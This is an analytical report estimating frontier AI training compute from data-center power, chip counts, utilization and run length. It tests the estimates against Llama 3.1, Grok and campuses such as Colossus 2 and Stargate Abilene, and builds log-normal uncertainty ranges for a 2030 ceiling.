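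Epoch AI thinks developers can add newly acquired chips in the middle of a run with some engineering effort, though EleutherAI members said that changing hardware partway through lengthened GPT-4's training. In Sevilla and colleagues' formula, without algorithmic progress, a developer whose budget is growing quickly should train for 9.1 months if it can't add chips, because waiting would buy a much bigger cluster. If it can add them, the best length is 3.6 years, the same as with a constant budget. Including algorithmic progress shortens the 3.6 years to 10.2 months.

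### Half the campus for one run

The full campus, with 300,000 Rubin GPUs at 20% of their FP8 peak and 80% goodput, would do 7.3e27 FLOP in 100 days. If the developer kept half of the GPUs for customers and experiments, a run on the remaining 150,000 would do half as much.

| Share of the campus | 100 days | 200 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 7.3e27 FLOP | 1.5e28 FLOP |
| Half | 3.6e27 FLOP | 7.3e27 FLOP |
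| One fifth | 1.5e27 FLOP | 2.9e27 FLOP |

A 200-day run on half the campus uses as many FLOP as a 100-day run on the whole campus, but it produces a weaker model. To finish on the same date, the longer run has to start 100 days earlier, when algorithms are about 26% less effective if they improve threefold per year. Its effective compute is therefore about a quarter less than that of the 100-day run on the whole campus, though still about 1.5 times that of a 100-day run on half the campus.

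The half-campus estimate may be slightly low. A run with half as many GPUs is interrupted about half as often, so its goodput should be higher than 80%. Inference on the other 500 MW might also leave some power unused. At the 21% headroom cited earlier, about 105 MW would be free, which could power some 32,000 more Rubin GPUs. That would enlarge the training run by about a fifth if the operator had the chips and floor space.

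## The formula tested on completed runs and operating campuses

At the 35% utilization assumed earlier for a campus of H100s, the formula comes within about 1% of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the best-documented large run. Part of that accuracy is luck, since utilizations of 30% and 50%, the ends of the usual range, would give errors of −13% and +44%. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are much weaker tests because the published estimates of their compute rest largely on the same kinds of inputs as the formula. The part of the formula that converts power to chips agrees to within about 9% with figures that SpaceX published for Colossus 2.

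### Llama 3.1 405B

A fair test needs a compute figure that doesn't depend on the number of chips or the length of the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the model's size and the number of tokens it trained on, which is enough to count the FLOP directly:

6 × 405e9 parameters × 15.6e12 tokens ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta reports the same total. Including attention raises it to about 4.1e25 FLOP, and Nvidia's count of 2.17e16 FLOP per 8,192-token sequence gives about the same result. Epoch AI uses 4e25, which is between Meta's total and the one that includes attention.

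The run's duration is less clear. Meta's paper counts interruptions over 54 days, but that is only a sample of the run. At the paper's speed of 400e12 FLOP/s per GPU, training on 16,384 H100s would take 67–73 days without interruptions, or 75–81 days at 90% goodput. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page with Meta's own training figures, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. That equals 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, which is within the range for 90% goodput.

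The formula then gives:

30.84e6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Using elapsed days instead of chip-hours makes the result depend on which duration the reader picks up:

| Duration | Where it comes from | Formula at 35% of BF16 peak | Error against 3.8e25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54 days | Meta's sample of interruptions | 2.6e25 FLOP | −30% |
| 72 days | Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of scaling | 3.5e25 FLOP | −7% |
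| 78 days | Published H100-hours | 3.8e25 FLOP | +1% |
| 89 days | Epoch AI's model data | 4.4e25 FLOP | +15% |

The 89 days may be consistent with the reported chip-hours. Meta's paper lists one stage of pretraining on 8,192 GPUs, and a run that spent about 21 days at that size and the other 68 on 16,384 GPUs would use the same 30.84 million hours. Calculating from chip-hours avoids having to know how many GPUs were running at each stage.

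Over all its chip-hours, the run achieved 35–37% of the BF16 peak, depending on whether the FLOP count includes attention. That fits the 41% Meta measured in steady training, multiplied by a goodput of about 90%. An estimate that used 41% for all 78 days would have been 18% too high.

Llama 3.1 is harder to use as a test of the step from power to chips. Epoch AI calculated its 27 MW figure by multiplying 16,000 H100s by 1,700 W, so dividing it by 1,700 W only returns the same 16,000 chips. A separate Epoch AI table gives 22 MW for the same run. Meta's paper, "The Llama 3 Herd of Models", mentions power swings of tens of megawatts across the data center, which is consistent with either figure.

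The figure of 1,700 W per chip can be partly checked against Meta's own budget of 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s, published in its later account of planning a GB200 cluster. The 16,384 GPUs would fill 1,024 racks and need 18.1 MW. Adding 9% for other IT equipment and then 20% for cooling and power conversion brings the total to about 24 MW, so 1,700 W per chip looks about 18% too high for Meta's servers. The 700 W listed on the catalog page under "Training Power Consumption" is much too low, since it is the rating of the GPU alone.

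### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI trained both models at Colossus, its first Memphis site, but published much less about them than Meta did about Llama. The table compares the inputs.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 16,384 H100s, published | At least 100,000 H100s, from company statements | Unclear |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million, published | 216 million, if 100,000 chips ran for 90 days | 246 million, estimated |
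| Site power | 22–28 MW, estimated from the chips | 150 MW from the grid, plus gas turbines | Unclear |
| Training compute | 3.8e25 FLOP, published | 3.5e26 FLOP, estimated | About 5e26 FLOP, estimated |
| Formula at 35% of BF16 peak | 3.8e25 FLOP | 2.7e26 FLOP | 3.1e26 FLOP |
| Difference | +1% | −23% | −39% |

Only the first column measures the formula's error. Epoch AI estimates the compute of less well-documented models from chip-hours and an assumed utilization, so comparing its estimates with the formula's mostly compares two guesses about utilization and duration.

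Higher utilization, a longer run or more chips could each explain the Grok 3 gap. On 100,000 H100s, the estimate of 3.5e26 FLOP would need 46% of the BF16 peak for 90 days, which matches the best published figure for a large H100 cluster, or 35% for 117 days, close to EPRI's guess of 120. Epoch AI puts Colossus at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 on February 17, 2025, the day xAI released Grok 3. Over the 168 days between those dates, 100,000 H100s running at 35% of peak would perform 5e26 FLOP. The 3.5e26 estimate is therefore feasible, but so is a figure half as large.

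At 1,700 W per H100, 150 MW would power 88,000 H100s, 12% fewer than the 100,000 usually quoted for Colossus. This agreement may be a coincidence, because the two figures may come from different dates. Cleanview, which tracks data-center projects, cites a utility document from May 2025 that put the site's grid supply at 150 MW. By then Colossus had 200,000 H100-equivalents, and 150 MW would have provided 750 W for each, barely more than the chip's own rating. Gas turbines supplied the rest, and aerial photos showed as many as 35 of them. A grid connection is a poor measure of site power at a campus that generates some of its own electricity.

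Epoch's power table lists 110 MW for Grok 3, or 1,100 W for each of 100,000 H100s, compared with about 1,340 W per H100 for Llama 3.1 in the same table. Both runs used H100s, so the difference must come from the chip counts or overheads assumed for each run.

The Grok 4 estimates don't fit together well. Epoch AI put the run at 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh of electricity, based on public statements from xAI that Epoch calls "often vague". Epoch also lists Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, which would require the GPUs to average 57% of their BF16 peak over those hours. No published run on H100s has come close to that, and Grok 4 used a lot of reinforcement learning, which tends to lower utilization. Either the estimate of hours is too low, the FLOP estimate is too high, or xAI trained largely in FP8, where the same work would be 29% of peak.

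The electricity figure doesn't help, because Epoch calculated it from the same hours, using 1,700 W per H100 and an average draw of about three-quarters of that. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI did disclose that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3, but that ratio can't be converted into FLOP without a figure for Grok 3.

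### The largest runs of 2026

No 2026 frontier run seems to have public figures for all three of chips, duration and compute. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run.

The best-documented candidate is Grok 5. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and now owns both Memphis sites. The company's *S-1/A*, filed for its stock-market listing, states that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2. By April, Colossus 2 had about 220,000 Blackwell GPUs, half GB200s and half GB300s. If Grok 5 used all of them for 100 days, at 20% of the FP8 peak and 80% goodput, the formula gives about 1.5e27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4.

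xAI could confirm or refute this prediction by publishing the model's active parameters and token count. The assumption that one run had all the chips is also generous, since Anthropic rents about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites.

### Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the Texas campus 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, from a mix of B200 and B300 GPUs (the chips in GB200 and GB300 racks). Its FP8 speed per watt of IT power is:

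1,018,696 × 1.979e15 FLOP/s ÷ 824e6 W ≈ 2.4e12 FLOP/s per watt

A GB200 GPU does 5e15 FLOP/s in FP8 and needs 2,083 W of IT power, including its share of the network. Dividing the two also gives 2.4e12 FLOP/s per watt. The two results differ by 2%.

Agreement that close is a sign that the numbers aren't independent. According to its data guide, Epoch AI usually estimates chip counts by dividing a site's IT power by the IT power per chip. At Abilene, it labels both the B300 chip type and the number of B300s as estimates. The later buildings have the same design as the earlier ones but slightly larger chillers, so Epoch assumed they hold the same number of servers with slightly more powerful chips.

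Abilene's total also grows in identical steps. An early record lists two buildings with 206 MW of IT power and 254,674 H100-equivalents, and both current figures are exactly four times as large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows the last step on November 1, 2026, when Abilene went from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. The match with the GB200's specification confirms that Epoch applied its factors consistently, but doesn't show whether the factors are right.

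The evidence on Abilene's power is more varied. Epoch AI collected six estimates of the total facility power of each building, from company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. That figure is what 50,400 GB200 GPUs would need under Epoch's own factors:

50,400 × 1,200 W × 1.74 × 1.4 ≈ 147 MW

So the preferred estimate probably started from a chip count. Dividing the lowest and highest estimates by the same 2,920 W per GPU gives 48,000 and 65,000 chips per building, which are 5% below and 29% above 50,400. That range reflects the uncertainty better than the 2% difference above.

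Four of the five largest campuses in Epoch AI's ranking have almost the same computation per watt, as the late November figures show:

| Campus | IT power | H100-equivalents | FP8 FLOP/s per IT watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 2.3e12 |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.6e12 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 2.4e12 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | 2.3e12 |
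| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | 2.4e12 |

New Carlisle is lower because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips. If they are all Trainium2s, the campus has about 830 W of IT power per chip. EPRI's figures for the site's first phase give 1,125 W of site power per chip, or about 940 W of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, so the campus figure is about 11% lower.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 is a better test because the company that owns the chips published both their number and their power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the SpaceX filing, which describes a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power" and a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW. These figures work out to 1,909 W per GB200 and 2,000 W per GB300.

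The filing does not make entirely clear what the 210 MW covers. SpaceX defines a related measure, Nameplate Compute Draw, as the number of GPUs multiplied by their "all-in power draw", excluding cooling and losses in power distribution. It is unclear whether this measure includes switches, storage and other equipment outside the GPU racks. Epoch reads the 210 MW as server power alone and adds 14% to get 239 MW of IT power.

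The table shows the predicted number of chips under both readings, using the earlier rack ratings of 132 kW for the GB200 and 135 kW for the GB300.

| Cluster | Published power | Chips if it covers servers only | Chips if it covers all IT equipment | Published chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GB200 | 210 MW | 115,000 (+4%) | 100,000 (−9%) | 110,000 |
| GB300 | 220 MW | 117,000 (+7%) | 103,000 (−6%) | 110,000 |

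Both readings come within 9% of the published count. With the lower GB200 rating of 120 kW per rack, the servers-only reading would be 15% above the published count. The all-equipment reading would match it almost exactly, because 120 kW per rack plus 14% comes to 1,900 W per GPU. If the all-equipment reading is correct, Epoch has counted the network twice, and the campus's IT power would be nearer 1,090 MW than 1,246 MW.

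SpaceX defines the nameplate measure by planned power per chip, so it probably calculated these figures that way. They show how much power an operator with access to the hardware reserves for each GPU, not how much the GPUs draw in training.

The reported totals are harder to reconcile. SpaceX puts the nameplate draw of its two Memphis sites at 1.0 GW on March 31, 2026, while Epoch puts Colossus 2 at 490 MW of IT power on April 6. If both figures are right, the original Colossus needs about 510 MW for its computers. Cleanview counts about 500 MW of supply there, roughly 300 MW from the grid and 198 MW from turbines, and that also has to run the cooling. SpaceX counts GPUs once they are installed, so its total probably includes some at Colossus 2 that Epoch doesn't add until June.

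At SpaceX's 1,909 W per GB200 and a peak PUE of 1.2, the 1 GW campus would support 383,000 to 436,000 GPUs, depending on what the 1,909 W covers. The earlier estimate of 2,500 W of site power per GB200 gives 400,000. At the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch uses for Abilene, a gigawatt would support only about 350,000.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Most operators don't publish figures like SpaceX's, so outsiders estimate a campus's power from what they can see. At most AI campuses, the cooling equipment stands outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI buys satellite images with a resolution of 30 cm per pixel or better, identifies the type of cooling unit, and counts the units and their fans. It then estimates the capacity of each unit from the number and diameter of its fans and the area it covers, using specifications for hundreds of cooling products:

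IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove.

Epoch's cooling model can closely match permit data, as it does for one building on Google's Omaha campus. The building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 W of cooling per 3 gallons per minute, that flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

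The model was less exact where Epoch had some other reference value, such as a power estimate based on chip count. Its results there fell between 77% and 118% of the reference. Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites are likely to be larger. Epoch estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Relying on product specifications can cause errors of up to a factor of 2, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

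The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch's model for cooling towers gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the machines were actually air-cooled condensers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them, although each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

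Other evidence can help identify such mistakes. Backup generators need air-quality permits that list their capacity, which often matches a site's peak power, though less often at the largest new campuses. Substations and gas turbines can also be used to estimate power. At Colossus 2 in June 2026, Epoch estimated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW, against 946 MW from the chip count. The chip count relies partly on a company claim, while the other two estimates come from physical equipment, so their agreement to within about 10% is fairly strong evidence that the chips were there.

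Images can also show when a site has less capacity than claimed. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Colossus 2 had only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch counted 239 MW of IT power in operation that month, because new condensers next to the building weren't finished.

If an outsider estimated from cooling equipment that the 1 GW campus has 833 MW of IT power, Epoch's 80% range would run from about 600 to 1,170 MW, enough for 290,000 to 560,000 GB200s. That range is far wider than the 9% uncertainty in power per chip at Colossus 2.

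The outsider also has to guess the type of chip. Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. If a campus of Rubin GPUs were mistaken for one of GB200s, its estimated FP8 speed would be less than half the real figure.

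## The 2030 ceiling and its sensitivity to each assumption

A campus with 1 GW of site power, filled with 2030 chips, would do about 1.8e28 FLOP in 100 days if one training run used the whole site, and about 9e27 if it used half. A reasonable range around the half-campus figure is 2e27 to 4e28. Most of that spread comes from how much of the campus the run gets, how long it lasts, and how much useful arithmetic each chip does. Cooling, servers and networks contribute much less to it.

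### Epoch AI's 2024 ceiling

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a single campus of 1–5 GW could support a run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, as an 80% interval. For a 5 GW campus it also gave two examples, about 7e28 FLOP in 100 days and 2e29 in more than 300 days. Both assume FP8 training on chips with four times the H100's FLOP/s per watt. A utilization of 35% reproduces the 100-day figure:

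- 5e9 W ÷ 1,700 W ≈ 2.9 million H100s
- 2.9e6 × 2e15 FLOP/s in FP8 × 4 ≈ 2.4e22 FLOP/s at peak
- 2.4e22 × 0.35 × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 7e28 FLOP

The 2030 ceiling is 1.4e28 FLOP per gigawatt, which corresponds to a peak of 4.7e12 FLOP/s per watt of site power. The fourfold gain comes from extending a trend of 28% a year over six years, which gives a factor of 4.4.

Epoch assumed training runs lasting two to nine months. At 1.4e28 FLOP per gigawatt per 100 days, 1 GW for two months gives about 9e27 FLOP, and 5 GW for nine months gives about 1.9e29. The published upper end is higher, at 3e29, so Epoch presumably also assumed faster chip progress or better utilization.

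Epoch also worked backward from the size of a training run to the power it would need. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2e29 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, FP8 to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW.

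Training across several sites raises the limit. Epoch estimated that one company could draw on 2–45 GW across the US, enough for 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP. Its ranges for the other constraints were mostly higher: 1e29 to 5e30 for chip manufacturing, 6e28 to 2e32 for training data, and 3e30 to 1e32 for delays in communication between chips. Epoch expected power to be the first of these to limit training.

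### Later estimates

In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that 10 GW of existing hardware at 30% utilization could do about 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. A GB200 rack rated at 132 kW needs about 196 kW of site power after adding 10% for other IT equipment and applying a PUE of 1.35. Ten gigawatts would therefore run about 51,000 racks, with a combined FP8 peak of 1.8e22 FLOP/s.

That is 5e27 FLOP per gigawatt, about a third of the 2024 figure. Most of the gap comes from the chips. On these assumptions, a GB200 does about 1.8e12 FLOP/s per watt of site power, while Epoch had projected 4.7e12 for 2030. Epoch noted that a 10 GW cluster would probably have better hardware by the time anyone built it, so the estimate is closer to a lower bound than an upper bound.

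EPRI and Epoch reversed the question in 2025 and estimated how much power the largest run of 2030 would need. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, efficiency by 33–52% and duration by 10–20%, power has to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year. EPRI's trendline reaches about 80 MW at the start of 2025:

- 80 MW × 2.2^5 ≈ 4 GW
- 80 MW × 2.6^5 ≈ 9.5 GW, using the median growth rate
- 80 MW × 2.9^5 ≈ 16 GW

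One gigawatt of H100s does 1.8e27 FLOP in 100 days in BF16. Over five years at the same growth rates, efficiency growth at the middle of EPRI's range multiplies that by 5.8, and 15% annual growth in duration doubles it, giving about 2.1e28 FLOP per gigawatt in a 200-day run. At 9.5 GW, the total is about 2e29 FLOP, the same as in Epoch's 2024 projection.

| Estimate | Power | Duration | Training compute | FLOP per GW in 100 days |
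| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2024, one campus | 1–5 GW | 2–9 months | 1e28–3e29 | |
| Epoch AI, 2024, example | 5 GW | 100 days | 7e28 | 1.4e28 |
| Epoch AI, 2024, example | 5 GW | Over 300 days | 2e29 | About 1.3e28 |
| Epoch AI, 2024, several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2–9 months | 2e28–2e30 | |
| Epoch AI, 2025, GB200s | 10 GW | 100 days | 5e28 | 5e27 |
| EPRI, 2025, median growth | 9.5 GW | About 200 days | 2e29 (calculated) | 1.0e28 |

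The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats EPRI's range of 4–16 GW and judges that current efforts to secure power can probably support runs on the scale of 10 GW. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, written in 2025, expects the largest models of 2030 to need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. If the baseline is Grok 4 at about 5e26 FLOP, that means about 5e29 FLOP.

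*Slowdown After 2028* estimates training compute from spending instead of power. It projects that a $140 billion training system in 2028 would do 1.5e22 FLOP/s in BF16, enough for a run of about 5e28 FLOP. On the same trend, spending would reach $770 billion by 2030, which the post considers unlikely unless AI becomes much more capable. Without that growth in spending, compute would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as chips get cheaper, and the largest run of 2030 would be about 1e29 FLOP.

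Assuming BF16 rather than FP8 roughly quadruples the power required. At 300,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, 1.5e22 FLOP/s takes 12.5 GW in BF16 but about 3 GW in FP8. At Epoch's typical capital cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost $375 billion in BF16 and less than $90 billion in FP8.

### Rubin and the 2030 assumption

On paper, Rubin already reaches the efficiency Epoch expected of chips in 2030. Nvidia's reference site, with 400,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, does 7e12 FP8 FLOP/s per watt, about 50% more than the 4.7e12 in Epoch's 2024 calculation. At 35% utilization, 1 GW would do 2.1e28 FLOP in 100 days.

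CSIS, a Washington think tank, was more optimistic about 2030, and Rubin doesn't quite reach its projection. In CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, the power needed per H100-equivalent falls from 1,400 W in 2024 to 249 W in 2030. Nvidia's reference site comes close, at about 280 W, but a training campus with 300,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt needs about 380 W. (The paper describes its trend as 28% a year, but a fall from 1,400 W to 249 W works out to a 33% annual gain in efficiency.)

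Training under realistic conditions achieves much less than Nvidia's headline figure. The table assumes 1 GW for 100 days, starts from Nvidia's specification, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Training compute | Share of the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400,000 GPUs, FP8, 35% of peak | 2.1e28 FLOP | 100% |
| 300,000 GPUs | 1.6e28 FLOP | 75% |
| And 20% of the FP8 peak | 9.1e27 FLOP | 43% |
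| And 80% goodput | 7.3e27 FLOP | 34% |
| And half of the campus | 3.6e27 FLOP | 17% |
| 400,000 GPUs, BF16, 35% of peak | 4.8e27 FLOP | 23% |
| 300,000 GPUs, BF16, 41% of peak, 80% goodput | 3.4e27 FLOP | 16% |

Without the dense packing, which Nvidia has tested only on inference, the total falls by a quarter. Even at 300,000 GPUs per gigawatt, Rubin's peak FP8 performance per watt is about 12% above Epoch's 2030 assumption.

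In BF16, though, Rubin's peak performance per watt of site power is only about twice the H100's, whereas Epoch assumed a fourfold gain before counting the switch to FP8.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, projected that by the end of 2027 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be able to do more than 225 training runs of GPT-4's size each month, using 16-bit speeds. At 2.1e25 FLOP per run, that is about 1.6e28 FLOP in 100 days. Rubin GPUs running at 41% of their BF16 peak would need nearly 4 GW to do that much training in the same time.

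### Low, central and high values

The next table gives a range for each factor in 2030. "Low" means the value that gives the least training compute, so the low case for PUE is the highest PUE.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | High ÷ low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site power | 1 GW | 2 or 5 GW | 10 GW | 10 |
| Number format, as peak FLOP/s per Rubin GPU | BF16, 4e15 | FP8, 17.5e15 | Mostly 4-bit, 30e15 | 7.6 |
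| Share of the campus | 20% | 50% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Duration | 60 days | 100 days | 270 days | 4.5 |
| Utilization, as a share of the FP8 peak | 14% | 20% | 35% | 2.5 |
| Gain in chip efficiency, 2026–2030 | 1.87× | 2.52× | 3.84× | 2.1 |
| Power reserved per rack, relative to the lower rating | 119% | 100% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Goodput | 70% | 80% | 95% | 1.4 |
| Peak PUE | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.04 | 1.3 |
| IT power per watt of chip TDP | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.46 | 1.3 |

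Site power is an input, so the calculations below use 1 GW and scale the result afterward.

The 4-bit value assumes that 15% of the arithmetic stays in 8-bit. The 20% share of the campus matches a projection of the share of a leading lab's computing that its training runs will use in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies now divide their power roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, so a campus with a typical mix would use about a third of its power for training. The durations cover Epoch's range of two to nine months, with 100 days as the middle value because most large runs have lasted about that long. EPRI's forecast of 200 days by 2030 falls inside this range.

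The three values for chip efficiency correspond to growth of 17%, 26% and 40% a year. The lowest rate is Nvidia's recent pace in BF16. The low value also fits a campus filled in stages between 2027 and 2030 with chips that improve at 26% a year.

The low case reserves the highest rated power for every Rubin rack. The high case reserves 80% of the lower rating. It draws on *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of off-grid power for US data centers that puts a server's average draw in large-scale training at 70–80% of its rated maximum. A site also has to cover peaks above the average, so reserving only 80% would probably require energy storage in the racks. Nvidia's figure of 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt implies about 75%.

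The PUE range runs from Epoch AI's assumption for non-hyperscale operators to the PUE Google reports for its most efficient campus. IT power per watt of chip TDP covers both the equipment inside the racks and the network, storage and other servers outside them.

The central values give this result for 1 GW:

- 1e9 W ÷ 1.1 ÷ (1,800 W × 1.67) ≈ 300,000 GPUs
- 300,000 × 17.5e15 FLOP/s × 2.52 ≈ 1.3e22 FLOP/s at peak, in FP8
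- 1.3e22 × 0.20 × 0.80 ≈ 2.1e21 FLOP/s of useful work
- 2.1e21 × 8.64e6 seconds ≈ 1.8e28 FLOP for the whole campus
- 1.8e28 × 0.5 ≈ 9e27 FLOP for half of it

The whole-campus figure is only about 30% higher than Epoch's 2024 estimate of 1.4e28 FLOP per gigawatt, even though the chips are 2.8 times as efficient as Epoch assumed. Lower utilization offsets most of the efficiency gain. The central case has 16% of peak after interruptions, while Epoch's calculation works out at 35% with no lost time.

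### Multiplying the extremes

The simplest way to combine the ranges is to take all the low values together, then all the high values. For 1 GW, this gives 1.4e26 to 4e29 FLOP, a 3,000-fold range. The low end is less than half the estimated training compute of Grok 3.

Part of the problem is that number format and utilization aren't independent, since chips achieve a smaller share of their peak speed in formats where that peak is higher. The all-low case combines BF16 with 14% utilization, which is half the lowest share of the BF16 peak among the published runs covered earlier. The all-high case assumes that a mostly 4-bit run reaches 35% of a peak 1.7 times as high as FP8's, which none of those runs has done.

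Number format and utilization are better combined into a single range for the useful speed of each chip. On a Rubin GPU, a BF16 run at 35% of peak does 1.4e15 FLOP/s, the central FP8 run does 3.5e15, and an FP8 run at 35% or a mostly 4-bit run at 20% does about 6.1e15. The high end is 4.4 times the low end, compared with 19 times if the separate ranges for number format (7.6) and utilization (2.5) are multiplied. Number format has the widest range of the technical factors when considered alone, but once utilization adjusts to it, the range is about as wide as those for duration and the share of the campus.

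This change narrows the range, but the all-high case (2.4e29 FLOP) is still 700 times the all-low case (3.4e26 FLOP). Both extremes are very unlikely. If each of the eight remaining factors had an independent 10% chance of falling below its low value, all eight would do so once in 100 million cases.

### Combining the ranges on a log scale

A Monte Carlo simulation gives a more useful range. It draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times and reports a range such as the middle 80% of the results. EPRI used this method and assumed that each factor follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This suits factors that are multiplied together, because each is as likely to be at least double its median as at most half of it.

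A product of independent log-normal factors is also log-normal, so an exact formula gives its range without the simulation. The steps are to take the natural logarithm of each factor's high-to-low ratio, square it, add up the squares, take the square root and exponentiate the result. The table treats each factor's low and high values as the ends of an 80% interval.

| Factor | High ÷ low | Logarithm | Squared | Share of the total |
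| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the campus | 5.0 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 33% |
| Duration | 4.5 | 1.50 | 2.26 | 28% |
| Useful speed per chip | 4.4 | 1.48 | 2.18 | 27% |
| Gain in chip efficiency | 2.1 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 7% |
| Reserved power | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Goodput | 1.4 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Peak PUE | 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1% |
| IT power per watt of TDP | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1% |

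The squares add up to 7.9. The square root of that is 2.8, and e^2.8 is about 17, so the top of the 80% range is about 17 times the bottom. The range runs from 2.2e27 to 3.7e28 FLOP. The median, calculated from the midpoint of each assumption's range on the log scale, is about 9e27 FLOP, almost the same as the central case.

EPRI's published simulation provides a check on the shortcut. Its inputs were yearly growth factors of 3.6–4.9 for compute, 1.33–1.52 for efficiency and 1.10–1.20 for duration. The logarithms of the high-to-low ratios are 0.31, 0.13 and 0.09, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.35. If the inputs are 90% intervals, as EPRI states for compute growth, an 80% interval is 0.78 times as wide on the log scale, or 0.27, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.31. EPRI's simulated range of 2.2 to 2.9 has a ratio of 1.32, while combining the extremes of all three inputs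 would have given 1.70.

Because the method squares the logarithms, the widest ranges dominate. Duration, useful speed per chip and the share of the campus account for 89% of the total. Measuring PUE, server overhead, reserved power and goodput exactly would shrink the range only from 17-fold to about 16-fold.

Widening those small ranges also changes little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.00–1.35 for the IT equipment outside the AI servers and a PUE range of 1.1–1.7, both wider than the ranges used here. Using that equipment interval and a worst-case PUE of 1.7 increases the overall range to about 18-fold.

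Those uncertainties matter more when estimating only how much computing capacity a given amount of power represents. Epoch converts OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25–2.19 million. Even with a published power figure, the high end of that interval is 1.75 times the low end.

A developer planning its own run also knows how long the run will last and how much of the site it will get. If the run lasts 100 days and uses the whole campus, the estimate for 1 GW ranges from 6.5e27 to 3.8e28 FLOP, about 6-fold. Useful speed per chip accounts for 70% of the remaining uncertainty, so a developer that has measured its training software on the actual chips would have removed most of it. An outsider usually doesn't know the run's length, its share of the site or the measured speed.

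### How correlations change the range

The 17-fold range assumes that the factors vary independently. If two factors tend to rise together, their errors add up and the range widens. If one tends to fall when the other rises, their errors partly cancel. For log-normal factors, each linked pair adds one term to the sum of squares:

2 × correlation × logarithm of the first ratio × logarithm of the second ratio

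Epoch AI's 2024 model links several of its inputs this way. Among the factors in this calculation, the strongest correlation is −0.7, between run duration and growth in GPU efficiency. Epoch reasons that when chips improve slowly, developers gain less by waiting, so they train for longer. For the ranges above, this correlation adds a term of 2 × −0.7 × 1.50 × 0.72 ≈ −1.5, which reduces the sum from 7.9 to 6.4 and the range from 17-fold to 13-fold.

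A correlation of −0.7 between chip progress and run length now looks too strong, because it implies that chip progress explains about half of the variation in run length. Algorithms are improving about threefold a year, so chip progress has only a small effect on the longest run worth doing. That limit is 9.6 months if chips improve 17% a year and 8.4 months if they improve 40% a year. The 1.2-month difference is small compared with the range of two to nine months for run length, and it disappears on a campus whose operator keeps its installed chips.

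Epoch also gives duration a correlation of +0.5 with growth in US data-center power, arguing that developers will train for longer if power is a large constraint. That argument seems to support a negative correlation, since developers would train for longer when power grows slowly. The sign matters when site power is uncertain. The table shows the 80% range for a 1 GW campus and for one whose power could be anywhere from 1 to 5 GW.

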